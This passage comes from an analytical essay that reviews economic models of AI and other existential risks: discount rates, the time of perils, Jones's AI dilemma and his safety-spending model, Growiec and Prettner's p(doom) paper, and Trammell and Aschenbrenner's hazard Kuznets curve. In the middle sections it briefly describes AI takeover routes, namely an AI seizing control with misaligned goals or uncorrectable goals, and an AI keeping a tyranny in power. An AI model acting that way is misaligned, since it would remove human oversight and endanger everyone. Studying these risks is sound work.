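The critique also cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks that Stern's hazard of 0.1% a year was at least ten times too high. A lower constant risk makes each percentage point of reduction more valuable, but proportional cuts in Ord's model are worth fv at any level of risk.

### Could AI end the danger?

Many people who believe in a time of perils expect advanced AI to end it. Thorstad leaves this argument out of his paper because he thinks it raises too many questions about AI to answer there, and in his 2022 post he claims only that the arguments that do not rely on AI are too weak. His objections therefore do not refute the version of the hypothesis that matters most for AI safety.

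Bostrom has suggested that a single AI, or a group of people in control of one, might govern the world and manage every other danger. In a less centralized version, many AI systems reliably pursue the goals people give them. They could detect engineered diseases early, check that countries keep to arms treaties, and outnumber any rogue system that somebody builds later. Once they control most of the world's computers and weapons, a new rogue system would have few resources to exploit.

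This would be a much larger change than the gradual gains in wisdom that Thorstad criticizes, and it could happen within decades. But for the later risk to be 0.1% a century, the whole arrangement's chance of fatal failure would have to stay below about that level, despite wars, software changes and sabotage. If its chance of failing were 1% a century, a 10% cut in a 20% risk would be worth at most about two centuries, even if the 20% risk lasted only for this century. An AI strong enough to prevent every attack could also keep a tyranny in power permanently, which would be an existential catastrophe without extinction. Nobody has built anything like these systems, so the case for them relies on argument rather than evidence of how they perform.

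If safely developed AI would protect humanity from every other threat, a proportional cut in the risk from its arrival is worth more when that risk is higher. If every later generation of AI will be as dangerous as the first, a higher risk doesn't change the value of a proportional cut at ρ = 0, and it makes an absolute cut worth less.

### Other ways to go extinct

AI safety also becomes less valuable if something else is likely to destroy humanity. Let a be the permanent hazard from AI and b the permanent hazard from everything else. Removing the AI hazard gains

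u/(ρ + b) − u/(ρ + a + b)

As in Growiec and Prettner's model, the other hazard simply adds to ρ. With a at 0.2% a year and u at 1, the gains in years of wellbeing are:

| Hazard from other causes | ρ = 1% | ρ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 667 |
| 0.1% a year | 14.0 | 250 |
| 1% a year | 4.5 | 14.0 |

A small hazard from another source, such as engineered diseases, greatly reduces the value of AI safety for a patient planner but barely affects it for an impatient one. At ρ = 0.1%, another hazard of 0.1% a year cuts the value of removing the AI hazard by more than 60%.

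Protection against one danger therefore makes protection against others more valuable, just as safety in one period makes safety in another more valuable. Suppose AI and engineered diseases each carry a permanent hazard of 0.2% a year and ρ is 0.1%. Removing either hazard gains 133 years, and removing both gains 800. Someone who works on AI safety has a reason to want others to prevent pandemics. The effect is strong because both hazards are permanent. If AI and disease instead posed one-off risks of 20% and 10%, removing the AI risk would raise the chance of surviving both from 72% to 90%. That is a gain of 18 points, only slightly less than the 20 points gained if disease posed no risk.

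In that case the larger risk also deserves slightly more attention, if the same effort would cut either risk by the same number of percentage points. Cutting the AI risk by one point raises the overall chance of survival by 0.9 points, because people who survive AI still have a 90% chance of escaping the disease. Cutting the disease risk by one point raises it by only 0.8 points.

### Catastrophes that leave people poorer

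The effect of other risks reverses when a catastrophe leaves survivors. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, study disasters such as nuclear terrorism and severe pandemics, each of which destroys a share of consumption. They ask what fraction of consumption society would give up, now and in the future, to prevent one kind of disaster. If η is above 1, that fraction is larger when other kinds of disaster may also happen.

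In their simplest example, there are two dates, today and a future one, and η is 2, so the wellbeing from consuming c is −1/c. (This scale can't represent extinction, because wellbeing falls without limit as consumption approaches zero.) People consume 1 at each date unless a disaster halves future consumption. If only one disaster threatens, it lowers future wellbeing from −1 to −2, and people would give up a third of their consumption at both dates to prevent it. If another disaster is going to halve future consumption anyway, the first one lowers future wellbeing from −2 to −4, and they would give up 40%. The first disaster now destroys less consumption, but each unit lost matters more to people who are already poorer. This effect is absent with extinction, because it leaves no poorer people.

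Preventing one disaster also makes the next one less worth preventing. Suppose people facing two disasters would give up 40% of consumption to avoid either one, but only 60% to avoid both. If each costs 35% to prevent, they should prevent one and accept the other. After paying for the first, they would give up at most a third of what they have left to prevent the second, which is less than the 35% it costs. The same can happen with many small disasters. If each costs 1.5% of consumption to prevent and people would pay 2% to prevent any one of them alone, Martin and Pindyck find that society should prevent only about 17 when η is 2, and 6 when η is 4, however many others remain.

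Part of this reasoning applies to extinction too. Paying for protection against one extinction risk leaves people with less to consume, so further sacrifices hurt more. But the protection also raises the value of the future, which makes the next safety measure more worthwhile. In Martin and Pindyck's model, preventing one disaster leaves society richer in the future and poorer today, and both effects count against the next project. Their model fits an AI cyberattack that wrecked power grids but left most people alive, not an AI takeover that killed everyone. A government that groups both as "AI catastrophe" cannot tell whether protection against pandemics makes AI safety more or less valuable.

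## How do economic models of AI treat the extinction hazard?

In two papers on AI and extinction, Charles Jones models the danger from AI as a single gamble. If humanity survives, the danger is over, so the hazard never becomes a lasting part of the discount rate. Growiec and Prettner also study such gambles, along with dangers that strike decades later or grow with the economy. The results depend heavily on how long the danger lasts, and also on how much the planner values a year of life.

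### How long to run a dangerous technology

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal version 2024), Jones asks how long society should use an AI that makes people richer but might kill everyone. While the AI is in use, consumption per person grows at a rate g and the extinction hazard is h per year. After T years, consumption per person has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−hT).

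Jones then compresses all of this into an instant. The growth and the risk arrive at once, and the survivors consume the same amount forever with no further danger from AI. T therefore measures how intensively society uses AI, not time on the calendar. Expected wellbeing is

e^(−hT) × u(c₀e^(gT))/ρ

One more year of use costs hu/ρ in expected wellbeing and adds g·c·u′(c)/ρ through higher consumption. Both terms contain 1/ρ, so the discount rate cancels. The planner should stop when

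u(c)/(c·u′(c)) = g/h

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today, since standard estimates value a year of life at about $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000 a year. This value rises as people grow richer, because extra consumption matters less to them while staying alive matters just as much. The planner therefore keeps using AI until this value reaches g/h.

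With growth at 10% a year and h at 1%, g/h is 10. The table gives the best choice for three values of η, the elasticity of marginal utility.

| η | Years of AI use | Consumption multiplied by | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If h is 2%, g/h is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never uses AI. Jones made up both hazard rates as illustrations, and moving from one to the other cuts the planner's use of AI from 40 years to none, so the 33% figure can't be used to set policy.

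The choice of η matters just as much. When η is above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling, so even enormous wealth adds little. Jones notes that economists mostly use values above 1. But Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, cites studies in which a 1% rise in income raises the value people put on their lives by only 0.5% to 1%. In Jones's model that percentage equals η + 1/6, which implies an η of about 0.3 to 0.8. A planner with an η this low would accept even more risk than the one in the top row.

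Compressing the risk into an instant does not affect the stopping rule. Suppose instead that society uses AI year by year, faces the hazard only while it does so, and stops growing when it stops using AI. Using AI a little longer still risks a future worth u/ρ and still raises all later consumption at the rate g, so the planner stops at the same level of consumption as before.

The rule depends on the danger ending when the use of AI ends. If each year of use instead permanently added 0.01 percentage points to the yearly hazard, ρ would no longer cancel. With η at 2 and the other numbers unchanged, a planner with ρ at 1% would use AI for about five years, while one with ρ at 0.1% would never start, because she cares more about the long future over which the added hazard would last.

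### When AI also lowers the ordinary death rate

In the second half of *The A.I. Dilemma*, society either adopts AI or doesn't. Adoption carries a one-time probability p of killing everyone at once. If it succeeds, either growth rises from 2% a year to 10%, or consumption immediately becomes infinite, which Jones calls a singularity. AI might also cut the ordinary death rate m from 1% a year to 0.5% by curing diseases. The table gives the highest p that the planner would accept.

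| η | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Singularity | Singularity, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

At an η of 2 or 3, fewer deaths are worth far more than unlimited consumption because they lower the discount rate. Jones adds up the wellbeing of everyone alive, and the population grows at the birth rate b minus the death rate m. The planner therefore discounts at ρ − b + m, and AI lowers this rate from 2% to 1.5%. If wellbeing per person stayed constant, that alone would make the future a third more valuable and justify a 25% risk of extinction.

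So policy does change the discount rate of Jones's planner, but through ordinary deaths rather than extinction risk. The effect becomes extreme when the planner is patient. When Jones lowers ρ − b to −0.45%, AI cuts the discount rate from 0.55% to 0.05% and makes the future about eleven times as valuable. With η at 2 and a singularity, the planner would then accept a 91% chance of extinction, compared with only 3.1% if AI didn't change the death rate.

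This result depends on what happens to births. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths mean a faster-growing population. If births fell as much as deaths did, ρ − b + m would not change, and the acceptable risk in the 10% growth case would drop from 29% back to 4.9%. Jones recognizes this concern and gives another example, in which the same number of people are born every year but live twice as long. A planner who adds up wellbeing without discounting would then accept a 50% risk. But the population doubles in this example, so it does not address the case where population size stays constant. People who care only about their own lives would welcome a lower death rate whatever happened to births.

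The results also depend on the assumption that AI is harmless after successful adoption. A lasting extinction hazard enters the discount rate exactly as the death rate m does. A hazard of 0.5% a year would therefore cancel the gain from halving the death rate, and the acceptable initial risk of extinction would fall from 29% to 4.9% in the main case and from 91% to 3.1% in the patient case. Even a hazard of 0.1% a year would lower the acceptable risk to 24% and 74%, respectively.

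Jones leaves out spending on safety and notes that it may be best to delay AI until researchers have made it safer. An extension on the EA Forum, also called *‘The AI Dilemma’*, adds a choice of how long to pause. An August 2025 update corrects the code, which had found only local optima, and reports that a pause is worthwhile in some cases.

### Spending to make the gamble safer

Jones's 2025 paper, on safety spending before a single gamble about ten years away, takes it for granted that society will develop AI. Society has income y over the period, spends s of it on safety (x in the paper), and consumes the rest. Everyone then dies with probability p(s). The planner maximizes

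u(y − s) + (1 − p(s))βV₁

where β discounts for the length of the period and V₁ is the value of life afterwards, which does not depend on s. Other extinction risks can enter through β.

The risk function is

p(s) = (1 − φ)p₀ + φp₀e^(−αs)

With no spending, the risk is p₀. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of it, and α determines how quickly. The planner spends until

u′(y − s) = −p′(s)βV₁

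This is the first-order condition for safety spending from earlier, with a one-off probability in place of the yearly hazard.

In his baseline, Jones sets p₀ to 1%, φ to one half and η to 2, and assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. He discounts at 1% a year and gives no weight to future generations. He values a life at $10 million, or 180 years of average consumption, but reduces this by a quarter because a 40-year-old with 40 years left will have only 30 when the gamble comes.

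With these numbers he finds that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for ten years. The share is 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, 16.9% if the period lasts five years, and 10.2% if it lasts twenty. When he includes a future population as large as today's and values each future life at twice that of a living American, the share rises to 29.5%.

Jones also ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, and the share of it that spending could remove ranged from none to all. With no weight on future generations, optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. Optimal spending was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. The average rose to 18.4% with some weight on future people, and to 20.7% when the initial risk could be as high as 10%.

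These percentages look too high for Jones's assumptions. GDP per person is about $85,000, so 15.8% of it for ten years comes to about $134,000 per person. In his model, that spending lowers the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, a cut of a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and even that would be worth only $50,000.

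The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the January and March 2025 versions. The risk function is based on ten years of safety spending, while the value of life is measured in single years of consumption. The planner therefore gets the benefit of ten years of spending while paying for only one.

Counting the full cost reduces optimal spending in the baseline to zero, because even the first dollar buys less than 50 cents' worth of safety. Spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk exceeds about 2.4%. Optimal spending is 8.3% of GDP if the risk is 5%, and 15.8% if it is 10%. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. With Jones's modest weight on future people, even his baseline risk of 1% would justify spending about 4.9% of GDP.

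In *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) calls the paper's core message "incontrovertible" but notes that Jones does not say who would do the spending. She suggests that each national government might spend on behalf of its own citizens.

Jones compares AI to the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans lost nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. Lashkari replies that everybody could see how many people Covid-19 killed and what prevention cost, whereas both are far less clear for AI. He also compares AI to climate change, whose dangers are more concrete and easier to predict than AI's. The United States spends about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on preventing and mitigating climate change.

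### If the gamble came back every decade

Jones does not study a danger that continues after his ten-year period. A later hazard would lower V₁, making it less valuable to survive the first ten years, so by the first-order condition the planner would spend less on reducing the risk in that period.

The effect is small for people who care only about their own lives. A hazard of 1% a year over their remaining 30 years lowers V₁ by about 13%. With an initial risk of 10% and the full cost of spending included, the best share of GDP to spend would fall only from 15.8% to 14.3%.

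Future generations would face the hazard for much longer. Suppose the planner gives them full weight, income stays constant, and every decade brings the same extinction risk and the same chance to reduce it. V₁ then depends on later safety spending, so the circularity returns. The table uses Jones's risk function and his value for a year of life, and again includes the full cost of spending.

| Initial risk per decade | ρ | Best spending if the danger ends after one decade | Best spending if it returns every decade |
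|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 7.5% | 6.6% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 32% | 27% |
| 10% | 1% | 32% | 27% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 54% | 36% |

If the danger returns, the optimal spending in the first decade is always lower, and it falls most when the risk is high and the planner is patient. But society would then have to keep paying in every later decade, so the total cost is higher.

The table assumes that each decade's spending protects only that decade. If safety research in the 2020s also made the 2040s safer, V₁ would rise with s and the first-order condition would gain another term:

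u′(y − s) = −p′(s)βV₁ + (1 − p(s))β × dV₁/ds

The added term is zero in Jones's model because there is no later danger for research to reduce. If the danger lasts, the term could outweigh the fall in V₁ and make optimal spending higher than in Jones's model.

### Dangers that arrive late or never end

*The Economics of p(doom)*, in its revised version of April 2026, compares a world without an AI takeover, where consumption grows at 1.75% a year, to several worlds in which AI makes all the important decisions and growth is much faster. Growiec and Prettner divide the path to catastrophe into four steps. Someone builds AI that can do all human work (probability p₁), and it takes over (p₂). Then either its goals are misaligned with human wellbeing from the start (p₃), or its goals are good at first but it can't correct them when circumstances change (p₄). The chance of catastrophe is

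p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If every step has a 50% chance, the total is about 19%, and the delayed route accounts for a third of it.

The delayed route can take several forms. An AI might pursue a definition of human welfare that leaves out something essential, such as fresh water, and do no harm until it discovers how to produce everything else without that resource. An AI might also stop working after people have forgotten how to run the economy themselves. Or the side effects of very fast growth could build up until they become deadly. Growiec and Prettner model the last case with a hazard that rises with consumption, so the total discount rate for wellbeing is ρ plus a hazard that changes over time.

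They then ask how much danger the planner would tolerate in exchange for faster growth. The table gives their results for ρ = 3% and 30% annual growth.

| | η = 1 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest acceptable date if extinction is certain | 42 years | 196 years | 379 years |
| Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% |
| Highest acceptable chance of extinction after 50 years, given a 0.003% immediate risk | Any | 1.2% | None |
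| Highest acceptable long-run hazard per year | 1.7% | 0.009% | 0.00004% |

One sentence in the paper gives 0.0028% for immediate extinction at η = 1.5, but the results and discussion give 0.28%. The long-run hazard in the bottom row rises with consumption towards a fixed limit. Growiec and Prettner also try a hazard that grows with the logarithm of consumption and has no limit. With this unlimited hazard and η = 1.5, their planner would never choose AI unless the link between consumption and danger were too weak for their calculation to detect.

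At η = 1.5, the planner tolerates a higher chance of extinction after 50 years than of immediate extinction because she discounts the delayed loss. At ρ = 3%, a loss in 50 years counts 22% as much as the same loss today.

If flow utility is constant, a permanent hazard h reduces expected welfare as much as a single gamble with extinction probability h/(ρ + h), as in the comparison of state and transition risks. When the risks are small, the acceptable yearly hazard is therefore about ρ times the acceptable one-off risk. At η = 1.5 and ρ = 3%, this gives 0.28% × 0.03, or about 0.008% a year, close to the result in the table. If ρ falls to 0.2%, the acceptable one-off risk drops from 0.28% to 0.08%, a factor of about 3.5, while the acceptable permanent hazard drops to about 0.00016% a year, a factor of 55. How much danger from AI a patient society should accept therefore depends on whether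 the danger is temporary.

Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population would accept a higher chance of immediate extinction because it cares more about the wealth that follows success. Their figures match this at η = 1, where the acceptable risk rises from 34% at ρ = 5% to 88% at ρ = 0.2%, but at η = 1.5 it falls from 0.28% to 0.08%. When η = 1.5, wellbeing has a ceiling that ordinary growth will eventually bring people close to without AI, so a patient planner has little reason to gamble.

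### Why the tolerated risks differ so much

At η = 2, Jones's planner accepts a 4.9% chance of extinction for 10% growth, while Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts only about 0.001% for 30% growth. Most of this gap comes from the different values the models place on life. Growiec and Prettner set wellbeing to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that much. By this measure, someone who now spends $47,000 a year would find life barely worth living on a dollar a year.

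This assumption makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption when η is 1.5, and about 47,000 when η is 2. Jones estimates 6, based on the values American agencies use. If Growiec and Prettner's planner also valued a year of life at 6 years of consumption, she would accept an immediate extinction risk of about 16% at η = 1.5, rather than 0.28%. Their claim that a planner with realistic risk aversion would accept almost no extinction risk therefore depends on a value of life far above the usual estimates.

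The problem is much smaller at η = 1, where their assumption makes a year of life worth about 11 years of consumption. Using this case, they calculate that people in a successful AI economy with ρ = 3% and 30% growth would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. If a year of life were worth 6 years of consumption, people would still give up about 80%.

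Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, but they do not model how spending reduces risk. Their figures are therefore the most that people would pay for complete safety, not the amount that society should spend, which can be much lower. In Jones's baseline, for example, halving a 1% risk is worth tens of thousands of dollars per person, yet the best spending is zero once he counts the full cost, because under his risk function each dollar reduces the risk too little.

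Growiec and Prettner also warn that nobody knows which η to use. A few political leaders or heads of AI companies may decide for everyone, and they think such people have shown unusually little fear of existential risk. An η of 1 or less might describe these decision-makers' choices better, even though most studies of individuals find a value above 1.

The same uncertainty affects ρ. Growiec and Prettner note that the discount rate may reflect several motives, including short-sightedness and the fear of one's own death or of human extinction. If a ρ of 3% is estimated from people's behaviour, some of it may already account for extinction, and a modeller who adds the AI hazard on top would count part of the danger twice. They therefore try values from 0.2% to 5%, which shows how much the answer depends on ρ but not how much of ρ is pure time preference.

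### Letting policy change the danger over time

In Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, the planner's only decision is whether to build the AI, and nobody can reduce the hazard afterwards. Jones's planner can reduce the hazard by spending, but only once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let society keep adjusting its safety policy as technology advances, though they do not model AI in particular.

Lashkari sketches how to extend Jones's model in this direction. In every period, society divides its resources y between consumption, safety spending s and AI development, here called a. The value of the future satisfies

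V = max over s and a of (1 − p)[u(y − a − s) + βE(V′)]

where E(V′) is the expected value of the future from the next period on. The chance of catastrophe p depends on safety spending and on the state of the world, which changes with earlier choices. Society can therefore learn how dangerous AI is as it goes along and adjust its plans. In Jones's model it must choose before it has learned anything.

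This formulation also makes safety and AI development part of the same decision. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the danger would affect how AI develops, so it is hard to treat safety as a separate expense. For example, a rule that delays a new system slows growth somewhat even if the government spends no money on it. He estimates that AI investment was only about 1% of American GDP when he was writing, so spending 15.8% on safety would have meant spending many times more on safety than on AI itself.

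Lashkari gives no numbers, and his equation is much harder to solve than Jones's. To get numerical results, one would have to specify how present safety spending affects the danger in later periods and whether that danger ever ends. The table compares each model's assumptions on these two points.

| Model | Where the hazard enters | What policy can do | How long the danger lasts | AI risk afterwards |
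|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, length of AI use | Survival probability e^(−hT), separate from ρ | Use AI for less time | Only while society uses AI; compressed into an instant | None |
| Jones, adoption of AI | One gamble at the start | Refuse AI | An instant | None, though fewer ordinary deaths may lower the discount rate |
| Jones, safety spending | One gamble at the end of the period | Spend to improve the odds | 10 years in the baseline, 5 to 20 in variations | None |
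| Growiec and Prettner, misaligned AI | One gamble at the takeover | Refuse AI | An instant | None |
| Growiec and Prettner, AI that can't correct its goals | A chance of extinction at a fixed later date | Refuse AI | 50 years in the main example | None if the AI can correct its goals |
| Growiec and Prettner, side effects of growth | Added to ρ every year | Refuse AI | Permanent | The hazard rises with consumption |
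| Lashkari, sketch only | A chance of catastrophe in every period | Adjust safety spending and AI development repeatedly | Not specified | Depends on earlier choices |

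## Does the hazard fall as a richer society spends more on safety?

New technology can endanger a society while making it richer, but a richer society can also afford more protection. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner work out which effect is larger if a planner keeps adjusting safety policy as technology advances. They find that the hazard can rise for a while and then fall towards zero, which would give an economic reason to believe in a time of perils. The model and parameters below come from the December 2024 version of the paper, which differs a good deal from the first draft of 2019.

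### Giving up consumption for safety

Technology A is the most that people could consume if they ignored the danger, and it grows at a rate g. The planner chooses x, the fraction of this potential that people actually consume:

C = Ax

The remaining fraction, 1 − x, is the price of safety. It includes direct spending, such as monitoring for new diseases, and whatever people forgo because a ban keeps a risky process out of use. The hazard is

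h = kA^α x^β

where k is a constant. If α is 1 and β is 2, doubling technology doubles the hazard at an unchanged x, and halving x cuts it to a quarter.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than α. Substituting x = C/A into the hazard gives kA^(α−β)C^β, so the hazard would fall if people kept their consumption fixed and put every gain from technology into safety. They therefore assume that society can make itself safe, and study whether it will choose to. If β were no greater than α, only a fall in consumption towards zero could prevent a catastrophe, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard as another way of destroying civilization. They also assume that β is above 1, which gives safety spending diminishing returns.

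Flow utility is

u = (1 − C^(1−η))/(η − 1)

for any η other than 1. Life at a consumption level of 1 is just as good as death, and if η is greater than 1, wellbeing can never exceed 1/(η − 1).

The continuation value V changes at the rate

V̇ = (ρ + h)V − u

which is the earlier equation for V, rearranged, with the same feedback between safety and the value of the future.

### Why the hazard rises and then falls

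Suppose the planner considers giving up another 1% of consumption. The loss of wellbeing is 1% of C × u′(C), which equals C^(1−η). In return the hazard falls by about β%, which saves β% of the expected yearly loss hV. The sacrifice is worthwhile if

βhV > C^(1−η)

At first it isn't. People are poor, so they feel the loss of consumption keenly, and there is little hazard to remove. The planner sets x to 1 and the hazard rises at αg a year. But the future grows more valuable as people get richer, and with η above 1 the cost of the sacrifice shrinks. Eventually the two sides meet, and from then on the planner keeps them equal:

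h = C^(1−η)/(βV)

When η is greater than 1, the numerator falls towards zero as consumption grows, while V approaches a ceiling of 1/(ρ(η − 1)). The hazard therefore falls, for the same reason that Jones's planner becomes more cautious as people get richer.

Economists use the term "Kuznets curve" for a rise followed by a fall. It is named after Simon Kuznets, who thought inequality follows this pattern as countries develop. Others have since described pollution in the same way.

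Oddly, the planner spends nothing on safety until the hazard peaks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner attribute this to their choice of hazard function, under which even the first safety measures have only a limited effect. In a variant where the first measures are extremely cost-effective, spending starts early, but the hazard still rises before it falls.

### Why survival depends on η

There is a chance of lasting survival only if the hazard accumulated over all future time is finite, and in this model that happens only if η is greater than 1. A falling hazard alone doesn't guarantee it.

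With η above 1, the hazard eventually falls by a constant percentage every year, so the total hazard over all time is finite. With η equal to 1, wellbeing has no ceiling and V keeps growing, but only in proportion to time, so the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t. If ρ and g are both 2%, α is 1 and β is 2, the hazard is about 1% a year after a century and 0.1% a year after a thousand years. This decline is too slow for the total to be finite, and every tenfold increase in time divides the chance of survival by ten.

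With η below 1, the value of extra consumption grows as fast as the value of survival, so the planner never becomes more willing to give up consumption for survival, and the hazard settles at a constant level. If η is 0.5 and the other numbers stay the same, the hazard settles at 0.5% a year, which gives civilization an expected lifespan of 200 years. A society that stopped growing at a hazard of 0.1% a year would last five times as long on average.

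Trammell and Aschenbrenner set η at 1.5 and cite several economists whose evidence supports a value above 1. Their calibration implies that a 1% rise in income raises the value people put on a year of life by about 1.75%. But the studies that Lashkari cited against Jones found only 0.5% to 1%, which in this model would mean an η between 0.25 and 0.75, too low for survival. The two kinds of evidence conflict, and neither comes from people nearly as rich as those whose choices would determine the outcome.

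### The December 2024 simulation

For their numerical example, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set ρ and g at 2%, η at 1.5, α at 1 and β at 2. The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. They chose k to give a hazard of about 0.1% in year 75 (2024), the figure from the *Stern Review*, and the initial technology level to make a year of life worth four years of consumption. They took ρ, η and g from the macroeconomic literature, but chose α and β partly to make the hazard's rise and fall easy to see, so the result is an illustration rather than a forecast.

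The chance that civilization suffers no man-made existential catastrophe from 2024 onward is about 65%. The table shows the path that follows from the equations.

| Year | Potential consumption (2024 = 1) | Share given up for safety | Actual consumption (2024 = 1) | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1 | 0% | 1 | 0.11% |
| 2049 | 1.6 | 0% | 1.6 | 0.18% |
| 2149 | 12 | 71% | 3.5 | 0.11% |
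| 2249 | 90 | 92% | 7.6 | 0.07% |
| 2349 | 665 | 97% | 17 | 0.04% |

The hazard eventually falls, but very slowly. It returns to its 2024 level only around 2150, then takes well over a century to halve. The chance of catastrophe is about 14% in the first hundred years and 9% in the next hundred, and a quarter of the accumulated risk comes after 2349. Supporters of the time of perils usually have a much shorter period in mind. Thorstad's argument that a long dangerous period makes safety nearly worthless is weaker here, though, because the risk per century is moderate and most of these civilizations survive.

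How fast the hazard falls depends on how safety measures work. In another version of the model, they act as independent backups, each catching a fixed share of the accidents that the others miss. The hazard then eventually falls by 1% a year instead of 0.4%, and halves about every 70 years.

The planner reaches the 65% while discounting at 2% a year for delay alone, so she cares little about the distant future. Changes in the hazard barely affect her hazard-inclusive discount rate, which stays between 2% and 2.2%. A planner with the same technology but a ρ of 0.1% would immediately give up about 62% of consumption, which would cut the 2024 hazard to about 0.016% and raise the chance of lasting survival to about 96%.

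Wealth can partly substitute for patience. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that better technology and a lower ρ both reduce the hazard late in the simulation. With their parameters, halving ρ lowers the late hazard by about 43%, while doubling technology lowers it by 13%. The two effects would be equal only if η were 3.

### A ten-year jump

Suppose that technology in 2024 suddenly jumped to its 2034 level and then grew as before. The hazard would rise from 0.1% to about 0.12%, so the jump would look dangerous to anyone alive at the time. But society would skip ten years of hazard totaling about 1.1%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that the probability of long-run survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points.

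This gain comes from less time at dangerous levels of technology on the way to safer ones. None of it comes from safety spending during the skipped decade, since the planner would have spent nothing. The jump also has to last, because if technology rose in 2024 and later fell back to its old path, people would bear the extra hazard without skipping anything.

### Stopping and slowing down

If technology stopped advancing in 2024, the hazard would stay at 0.1% forever and extinction would eventually be certain. Yet for more than 250 years, the stagnant society would be more likely to have survived than the growing one, because it would avoid the peak in the hazard. A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, an online discussion of the 2020 draft, objected that speeding up makes less sense if the peak is high enough. In the model, a slower society must cross the same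 peak and takes longer to do it, so a high peak is no reason to slow down. It is a reason to stop permanently only for someone who gives little weight to what happens after the first few centuries.

Growth can also be too slow for a society to survive, even if it makes the society richer without limit. If technology grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, survival is possible with these parameters only if the power is greater than five.

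All of this assumes state risk. For transition risk, the result depends on ζ, the exponent on the speed of progress in the hazard formula. As before, if ζ = 2 and safety policy stays the same, doubling the speed doubles the total risk.

A planner who is already spending on safety responds to faster progress by spending more. With η at 1.5 and β at 2, her response is strong enough that a brief doubling of the speed at ζ = 2 *lowers* the risk of reaching a given level of technology by about a third. More generally, a brief acceleration lowers risk if

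ζ < 1 + β/(η − 1)

which here means any ζ below 5. Before safety spending begins, the limit is only 1.

A high η makes this condition harder to meet. With η at 4, the limit drops to about 1.7, and if ζ = 2, doubling the speed of progress raises the risk by 15%. Each further cut in consumption hurts people with a high η so much that they add little safety when progress speeds up.

The result also depends on the assumption that simultaneous projects can share the same protection, as with wastewater monitoring. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their formula overstates the advantage of running experiments at the same time, and that acceleration would probably not lower transition risk in some other plausible models.

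When only new developments are dangerous, a complete halt is the safest path, because society never runs the later experiments. Slower growth still leads to all of them, and in Jones's models, where ζ is 1, it leaves the total risk unchanged.

### The December 2025 revision

In the version of 23 December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner instead ask what rate of technological growth minimizes total risk, and conclude that it "is typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth increases consumption and reduces risk, so there is no trade-off. They criticize earlier work for studying static settings in which stagnation is perfectly safe.

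According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, faster growth increases transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the speed of experimentation. The safest growth rate may then be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

A simple example shows how much this leaves open. Let v be the speed of progress relative to today's, and suppose that at today's speed the state hazard is 0.08% a year and the transition hazard is 0.02%. If the transition hazard grows with the square of the speed, the risk of covering what is now one year's progress is

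0.08%/v + 0.02% × v

That comes to 0.10% at today's speed, 0.17% at half speed and 0.08% at double speed, which is the minimum. If we swap the two hazards, so that most of the danger comes from new developments, the minimum is at half of today's speed. The safest growth rate is positive in both cases, but society would have to speed up to reach it in the first and slow down in the second.

This version is therefore more qualified than the slogan that growth makes people safe. 2PM interprets it as showing that a pause only lengthens exposure to danger. That is right for a permanent halt to all progress in a world with state risk, but it does not necessarily hold for a society already growing faster than the safest rate, or for a pause in one especially dangerous technology while others advance.

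### When governments do too little

In the simulation, a planner always chooses the best policy for the whole world, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite reasons to doubt that real governments come close. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, although the relevant total is probably much larger because it includes what people give up because of regulation. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley estimated that $400 billion, well spent over ten years, would cut the decade's risk of 1.85% by at least 0.1 percentage points.

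That is a 5% cut in risk for about 0.06% of world consumption, which implies a β of about 87, compared with 2 in the simulation. With a β of 87, the simulation's planner would already be giving up more than 3% of consumption, and the hazard would be about 95% lower. Either the estimate is far too optimistic about safety spending in general, or governments are neglecting a cheap way to reduce risk, as Shulman and Thornley believe.

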